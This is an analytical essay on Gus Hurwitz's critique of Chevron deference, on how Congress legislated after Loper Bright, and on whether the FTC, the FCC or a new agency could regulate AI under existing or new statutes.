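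### Why a legislator might prefer a vague law

By 2018 the FCC had changed its classification twice while Congress left the statute alone, and Hurwitz thought Chevron was partly to blame. He made the argument in a June 2018 post on Truth on the Market, a blog run by ICLE, and developed it into an essay, *Chevron's Political Domain* (Hurwitz 2019).

Chevron had two steps, and Hurwitz jokingly imagined a third, at which Congress corrects any mistake the agency or the court has made. No such step exists. Nobody can make Congress act, and amending a statute is slow and politically difficult.

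A congresswoman who thinks the FCC has misread the Communications Act could look for votes to amend it, which means bargaining with the other party and perhaps failing. Or she could tell voters that her party must win the White House and appoint a new FCC chair. The second course is easier for her and helps her party, and it can work because a new administration may legally replace one reasonable reading with another. Hurwitz's example was a 2018 vote in Congress on restoring the net neutrality rules. The measure had very little chance of becoming law, but its supporters promoted it as an election issue.

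Vague laws also let legislators in both parties say they have solved a problem when they have only handed it to an agency. Later they can campaign on whatever the agency does about it.

Hurwitz worried that Congress was giving away its power, whereas most complaints about the separation of powers concern one branch taking power from another. He thought judges were helping Congress do this. Courts are supposed to check Congress, but when they let an agency fix a badly written statute by interpreting it, legislators face no consequences for writing it badly. He therefore wanted judges to refuse deference and decide for themselves what the statute meant. A new president could not undo that reading, so anyone who disliked it would have to go to Congress. He thought agencies should get less deference on more politically important questions. He was even willing to let judges make a political decision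 if it provoked Congress into making its own.

Hurwitz writes that after such a ruling "Congress must do something." But if Congress does nothing, the judge's reading remains the law, and the party that likes it has a strong reason to block a bill. A ruling forces Congress to act only if nearly everyone finds the ruling unacceptable. Legislators can also campaign on who appoints the judges, much as they do on who appoints the FCC's chair. Hurwitz offered the theory as an intuition that needed testing, and thought it probably applied more to major questions than to mundane statutory terms.

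### Partisan judges and partisan legislators

Hurwitz was responding to research that seemed to show Chevron making government less partisan. In *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (2018), Barnett, Boyd and Walker examined 1,613 agency readings of statutes in about 1,380 published appeals-court opinions from 2003 through 2013. In these opinions, judges considered Chevron deference or the weaker Skidmore respect. The researchers labeled a reading conservative if it favored, for example, employers or companies accused of pollution, and liberal if it favored employees, immigrants or civil rights plaintiffs. They compared how often liberal and conservative judicial panels agreed with each kind.

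The most liberal panels accepted 18 percent of conservative readings without Chevron and 51 percent with it. The most conservative panels accepted 18 percent of liberal readings without Chevron and 66 percent with it. Some partisanship remained under Chevron. Acceptance rates for liberal readings still differed by 25 points across the ideological range of panels, compared with 63 points without Chevron.

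Earlier studies had concluded that Chevron did little to restrain judges. In one study of about 170 D.C. Circuit cases, panels were 31 percent more likely to defer when they liked the agency's policy. Those studies looked only at Chevron cases, so they could not show how judges behaved without the doctrine. The newer comparison is better, though it is not an experiment. Chevron usually applied to readings that agencies had adopted through formal procedures, which may have been stronger to begin with. That could explain why agencies won more often, but it does not easily explain why liberal and conservative judges moved so much closer together.

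Judges also had some freedom to decide when a statute was ambiguous. Barnett and colleagues found that both liberal and conservative panels were more likely to call a statute clear when they disliked the agency's reading. They also cite Judge Raymond Kethledge, who wrote in 2017 that in nearly ten years on the Sixth Circuit he had yet to find a statute ambiguous at Chevron's first step. He was later one of the three judges who struck down the 2024 net neutrality rules.

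In Law & Liberty's *Chevron Bias, Illustrated by Statistics*, the legal scholar Philip Hamburger dismissed the finding as obvious, since judges will of course disagree less when the Supreme Court forbids them to use their own judgment. Hurwitz agreed that it was "almost tautological" but thought it worth confirming. He objected that the researchers had measured the effect on judges when the important question was the effect on Congress. A rule that reduces partisanship among judges could increase it by more among legislators.

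That is possible, but Hurwitz had no figures for Congress to weigh against those for judges. He pointed out that American government had become more politicized in the roughly thirty years since Chevron, but many other things also changed in that time. The evidence that ending deference has a drawback is therefore much better than the evidence that it would bring the benefit he hoped for.

### Congress after Loper Bright

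If deference kept Congress from legislating, its end in 2024 should eventually produce clearer statutes. The early signs were poor. The Congressional Research Service lists several broadband bills from the two Congresses between 2019 and early 2023. Some would have written basic neutrality rules into Title I, and others would have put broadband under Title II. Either kind would have settled the dispute, but Congress had enacted none of them when the Sixth Circuit ruled.

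Congress did no better at drafting statutes in general in the first year after Loper Bright. Twenty Republican senators formed a working group after the decision, and their chairman, Eric Schmitt, complained in *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report* (2025) that Congress "has sat on its hands." The group met five times and wrote to 101 agencies about the decision, twenty of which did not reply. The report proposes new laws and includes a guide to help legislators avoid delegating power by accident. For quick results, Schmitt recommended the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress repeal recent regulations by simple majority if the president agrees. The Senate had already voted to repeal several Biden-era rules this way. But repealing a rule does not make the statute behind it clearer, and it is easiest just after a new party takes the White House, so it fits the partisan pattern Hurwitz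 described.

A year is too short to refute him, since legislators may need time to learn that they can no longer rely on agencies to settle what a vague law means. Congress also has other reasons not to act. Schmitt doubted that serious reform could get the sixty votes that most bills need in the Senate, an obstacle unrelated to how judges read statutes. Republicans, who controlled Congress in 2025, had little reason to act on net neutrality because the Sixth Circuit had already given the FCC's Republican chairman the result he wanted.

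Hurwitz may also have cause and effect partly reversed. Lyons, who welcomed Loper Bright, writes that presidents of both parties turned to agencies because Congress was unable or unwilling to legislate. Elinson and Gould (2022) likewise say that frequent gridlock in Congress is part of why the parties came to disagree about Chevron. If gridlock came first, ending deference removes a way around it but doesn't end it. Congress also wrote vague laws long before it could count on deference. It left "unfair methods of competition" undefined in 1914, seventy years before Chevron. A legislator who wants to avoid a hard choice can still write a vague law and blame judges for how they interpret it.

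Pressure on Congress may come instead from the states. California, Washington and New York have adopted their own net neutrality rules, and federal appeals courts have said that the FCC cannot override such rules if internet access is an information service. The providers that won in the Sixth Circuit may eventually ask Congress for a single national law.

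## Which agencies could regulate AI, and whether to create a new one

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so a federal agency that wants to regulate AI must rely on a statute written for something else. Hurwitz has said much less about AI than about the FTC and the FCC, and he does not seem to have written on whether Congress should create an AI agency.

### What Hurwitz has said about AI

His fullest remarks come from *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode by Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson (2025), released that September. "Why in the world should we have AI policy?" he asked. He said nobody had a transistor policy when Bell Labs was developing the transistor, or a steam engine policy in James Watt's day, although patent law, tort law and, for Bell Labs, the FCC were in the background. He guessed offhand that about 90 percent of AI laws merely forbid people to use AI for something already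 illegal. He agreed that AI raises hard questions, but he thought the scattered state of the debate was healthy because big statutes tend to follow a crisis, and legislators often respond to a crisis badly.

This is in slight tension with his abdication argument, that judges should push Congress to make decisions. He could answer that he objects to agencies deciding in Congress's place, and that Congress may reasonably decide to wait. But it is hard to tell whether Congress has chosen to wait or is avoiding the subject.

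Hurwitz was also suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for it before the Senate in 2023, Hurwitz called the request self-serving, since rules hinder newcomers and established companies get to help write them. He added that cooperation between companies and the government can do some good, as it did with AT&T. He called the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 "a bag of promises," according to Baker (2023), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. In the same episode he doubted that the FCC had jurisdiction for its cybersecurity label on connected devices, or the EPA for its rules on the cybersecurity of water systems. The EPA withdrew its rules that October, after several states sued.

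### The FTC, from false advertising to "accuracy"

The FTC can pursue a company that lies about an AI product under existing law. Section 5 bans deceptive practices, which in the agency's view means claims likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision to buy. In 2024, under Lina Khan, the FTC announced five such cases as Operation AI Comply. Jung (2025) lists among them a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised an "AI lawyer." The FTC alleged the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

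Loper Bright hardly affects a case like that, because the dispute is over what the company claimed and whether it was true. The FTC did not need deference to call a false advertisement deceptive. It did claim deference in the Wyndham data security case, although a person familiar with the agency told Axios (2024) that it had never used a Chevron argument in its litigation.

The FTC Act's ban on unfair practices goes further, covering any practice that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In 2023 the FTC applied this ban to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. This was a modest extension of a settled power, since the injury was real and the legal test was old. But the agency again faulted a company for lacking "reasonable" safeguards, the vague standard Hurwitz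 criticized in data security.

The FTC had a weaker case against Rytr. The company sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review, including details the user had never supplied. The FTC charged it mainly with supplying a tool that others could use to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled in 2024, with two Republican commissioners dissenting. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC set the order aside, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) reports. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees this as a change in the FTC's standard, from possible misuse of a tool to evidence that consumers were harmed.

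Because Rytr settled, no judge ruled on whether the FTC's original reading of Section 5 was right. The FTC reversed itself about a year after finalizing the order. Chevron had already been overruled and played no part in the reversal. An agency that works through settlements can change its policies after an election just as easily without the deference Hurwitz blamed for such changes. The episode supports his old complaint about settlements better than his complaint about Chevron.

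The FTC made its boldest claim about AI under a Republican administration. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the agency to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs. TechFreedom, a technology think tank, urged the agency in a March 2026 letter to seek public comment first, describing possible conflicts between state and federal law as a complex question. On July 1 the FTC published a draft policy statement for comment. In passages quoted in TechFreedom (2026), the agency reasons that people who ask an AI system a question often expect accuracy without requesting it, so a developer that builds in an undisclosed ideological bias would contradict an implied claim of accuracy. The executive order suggests that a state law requiring such a bias would therefore force companies to deceive people.

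Deception law has long covered implied claims, but this argument would also require the FTC to decide which answers are neutral, which is new. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that language models represent statistical patterns in language and that many requests have no single correct output. Inserra, Huddleston and Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, share some of the FTC's worries about state laws. Their comment on the draft statement, *Public Comment re*, urges the agency to be restrained about its own authority.

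A judge would now decide independently whether "deceptive" covers this, and would give a policy statement only as much weight as its reasoning justified. The FTC might do best to treat what chatbot users expect as a question of fact, where courts still defer to agencies, but it would then need evidence of those expectations. A judge might also ask whether Congress clearly authorized a consumer protection agency to police the political slant of AI systems.

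Ferguson seems to want a limited role in most other respects. He told lawmakers in April that the FTC should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In January, his head of consumer protection had said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules.

### The FCC, from robocalls to state laws

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids many calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has consented. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC adopted a ruling on February 2 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, and released it on February 8, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial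 Intelligence*. The ruling covers both wholly synthetic voices and clones of real people, as the law firm Mintz (2024) explains. The FCC also confirmed an earlier ruling that the act applies when a live agent chooses which recorded messages to play during a call.

The Supreme Court weakened the FCC's power to interpret the act in June 2025, when it decided McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson. The act lets people sue callers for at least $500 a call, and many trial judges had treated the FCC's interpretations as binding in those suits. A company that disliked an interpretation was supposed to challenge it in an appeals court soon after the FCC adopted it. In McLaughlin, the Court held that trial judges must interpret the act themselves, while giving the FCC's view appropriate respect.

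A company sued over an AI voice can therefore argue that the FCC was wrong. It would probably lose, because a cloned voice is "artificial" on any ordinary reading, and a court could reach that conclusion without deferring to the FCC. The rule on live agents looks less secure, because a human takes part in the call as it happens.

In July 2025 the White House asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act. The December executive order told the agency to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. TechFreedom (2025) had already told the White House that the FCC lacks the authority to override state AI laws. TechFreedom's senior counsel says in a short statement that courts are unlikely to uphold the override of state laws that do not directly affect communications networks,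 and that Congress should override them instead.

The net neutrality cases support that view, because appeals courts made the FCC's power to override state rules depend on its power to regulate the service. A chatbot company uses the network much as any customer does, so it is further than Comcast from what the FCC regulates.

Congress's record makes the claim harder to defend. The House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the final bill omitted it, and Republicans tried again that November through the annual defense bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025). In West Virginia v. EPA, the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar program against the agency. Hurwitz's main objection to the 2015 net neutrality order would apply at least as strongly to AI.

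### Writing a law for a new agency

The best-known call for an AI agency came in May 2023, when Altman asked senators for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*). The most recent is Ramzanali and Lenhart's, in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). By regulatory debt they mean the problems that build up from governing new technology with laws written for other industries. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

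Others propose something smaller. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and Congress wrote the securities laws it enforces. Representative Liccardo proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, identify the industry's best safety practices. A model that met them would be protected from liability under state law for the category of risk they address.

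Justice Kagan raised the legal difficulty at the Supreme Court argument in January 2024, five months before the Court decided Loper Bright. She imagined Congress passing an AI statute, knowing that the law would have gaps because it could not foresee how the technology would develop. She doubted that Congress would want judges to fill them. Suppose the statute required safety tests before a company "deploys" a model, and a company let only its own engineers use an untested one. Under Chevron, an agency could have decided whether that was deployment, but now a judge decides unless Congress has given the choice to the agency.

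Congress would have to delegate such choices explicitly. It could tell the agency to define "deploy" and "covered model" by regulation. That may not be enough, because the Sixth Circuit held the FCC to the 1993 meaning of a term Congress had told the agency to define. A careful drafter would also instruct the agency to revise its definitions as the technology changes and list the factors it must consider.

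To avoid the fate of the noncompete rule, an AI statute should expressly grant the power to make binding rules and set a penalty for breaking them. A judge would still decide whether the agency's rules stayed within that grant, as she would for the FCC's rules against discrimination in broadband access. The government defended those rules as made under an express delegation, according to Truth on the Market's *How This Supreme Court Term Might Affect the FCC's Digital-Discrimination Rule* (2024).

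The major questions doctrine matters most for an agency's strongest powers. If Congress wants an agency to license developers, block a release or order a model withdrawn, it should name each power in the statute. A general duty to "promote AI safety" would invite the kind of challenge that ended the EPA's power plant rule. Congress should also specify which state laws the federal statute replaces.

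The Constitution requires Congress to supply some principle to guide an agency when it delegates power, but this limit is loose in practice. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation under which the FCC collects money to subsidize phone and internet service. *Nondelegation and the Limits of Agency Authority* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), by a participant in a panel on the case, finds the decision entirely consistent with Loper Bright. An agency can exercise broad discretion as long as Congress actually delegated it.

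This exposes a gap in Hurwitz's argument. A new AI statute would meet his demand that Congress, not an agency, decide who has authority over a new technology. But Congress could meet every legal requirement above and still tell the agency only to require "reasonable" tests. Legislators would then have left the hard choice to the agency, as they did under Chevron, and the next administration could redefine "reasonable." Although Loper Bright prevents accidental delegation, it does little to stop Congress from delegating deliberately. His work suggests he should want a statute in which Congress itself settles who must test, for what dangers, and what happens after a failed test.

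### An agency under the president's control

In 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. Hurwitz called Humphrey's Executor, the precedent that protected her, "dead precedent walking," according to ICLE's *Communications Daily Quoted Gus Hurwitz on AI Boom*. He expected the Supreme Court to limit the precedent in Trump v. Slaughter, and in June 2026 the Court overruled it.

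Congress could still create an AI commission with members from both parties serving staggered terms. But the president could probably dismiss any members who resisted him, so the agency would follow the White House more closely than the old FTC did. Hurwitz said the president's position is that these agencies make political decisions and should answer to him. Hurwitz added that if their disputes do not rest on technical expertise, perhaps they belong "in the political domain."

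AI raises some questions that are largely technical, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and others that are mostly not, such as whether a chatbot is politically neutral. An agency without independence would be least suited to the second kind, where a change of president would matter most.

Congress can limit the swings by writing more requirements into the statute, since a president can replace commissioners but cannot repeal a testing requirement. But Congress is slow to amend statutes, and a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model may catch the wrong models within a few years. Kagan's point about foresight is strongest here. A reasonable compromise would be for Congress to set the duties and penalties and let the agency update the technical definitions.

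### Would it be wise?

ICLE opposed a single regime for AI in its 2023 comments to the Commerce Department, *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, by Stout, Albrecht and colleagues. Hurwitz is not among the six authors, and three other colleagues wrote ICLE's 2025 comments. Stout and colleagues warn against "regulatory overaggregation," which means putting unlike things under one abstract label. A law broad enough to cover everything people call AI might cover nearly all software. They compare AI to photography, since cameras can be used to invade privacy or plan a burglary, but the law punishes the intrusion and the burglary and has no general regime for cameras.

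Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC who later appeared on the podcast with Hurwitz, made a similar case to The Federalist in May 2023. He would leave self-driving cars to the agency that knows vehicles. He also thought licensing would protect the largest companies, because the surest way to keep out competitors is to make it illegal to compete without a permit. Critics on the left share part of that suspicion. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout lists an AI-only regulator among the industry's demands, along with immunity from collusion laws and the override of state laws.

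Hurwitz's worry about how agencies' mistakes get corrected would also apply to a new AI agency, but this is an inference. He was writing about competition law, where he put great weight on stability, and stability is worth less when the technology changes faster than the rules.

The comparison with cameras works for most uses of AI. An employer that discriminates with software is still discriminating, and an existing agency can pursue it. The comparison works less well for testing the most powerful models before release, because harm may come before any agency has a case to bring. None of the FTC and FCC powers described above clearly allows an agency to require such tests. Stout and colleagues would themselves consider new controls where AI creates a new kind of harm or falls outside existing law. An agency that only tested the most powerful models could meet that standard. Ramzanali and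 Lenhart want a broader agency that also handles competition and data protection, which would overlap with the FTC and be much more open to the criticism of overaggregation.

A specialist agency could also gather knowledge that is now scattered across the government, and it could investigate companies. An article in Lawfare argues that without agencies' investigative powers, officials would see little of the data and decisions that developers keep as trade secrets. Chilson concedes that government lacks technical knowledge. Congress could pay for more experts at existing agencies, but that would not give the FTC authority to inspect a model when the agency has no reason to suspect deception, unfairness or a threat to competition.

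The case for a new statute has also grown stronger since Hurwitz asked why anyone needs AI policy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Improvised executive action gives companies less warning than a statute would, and it gives courts less to review. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, warns that executive action brings "regulatory whipsaws" and that only Congress can create a framework that outlasts an administration, much as Hurwitz did about net neutrality.

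Members of the Congress elected in November 2026 have shown interest in passing AI legislation. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes that any bill must survive a likely veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A broad new agency therefore looks unlikely before 2029. A narrow law on AI testing, perhaps administered by the Commerce Department, has a better chance. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that any federal framework must override state laws, which could become a condition of passing one.
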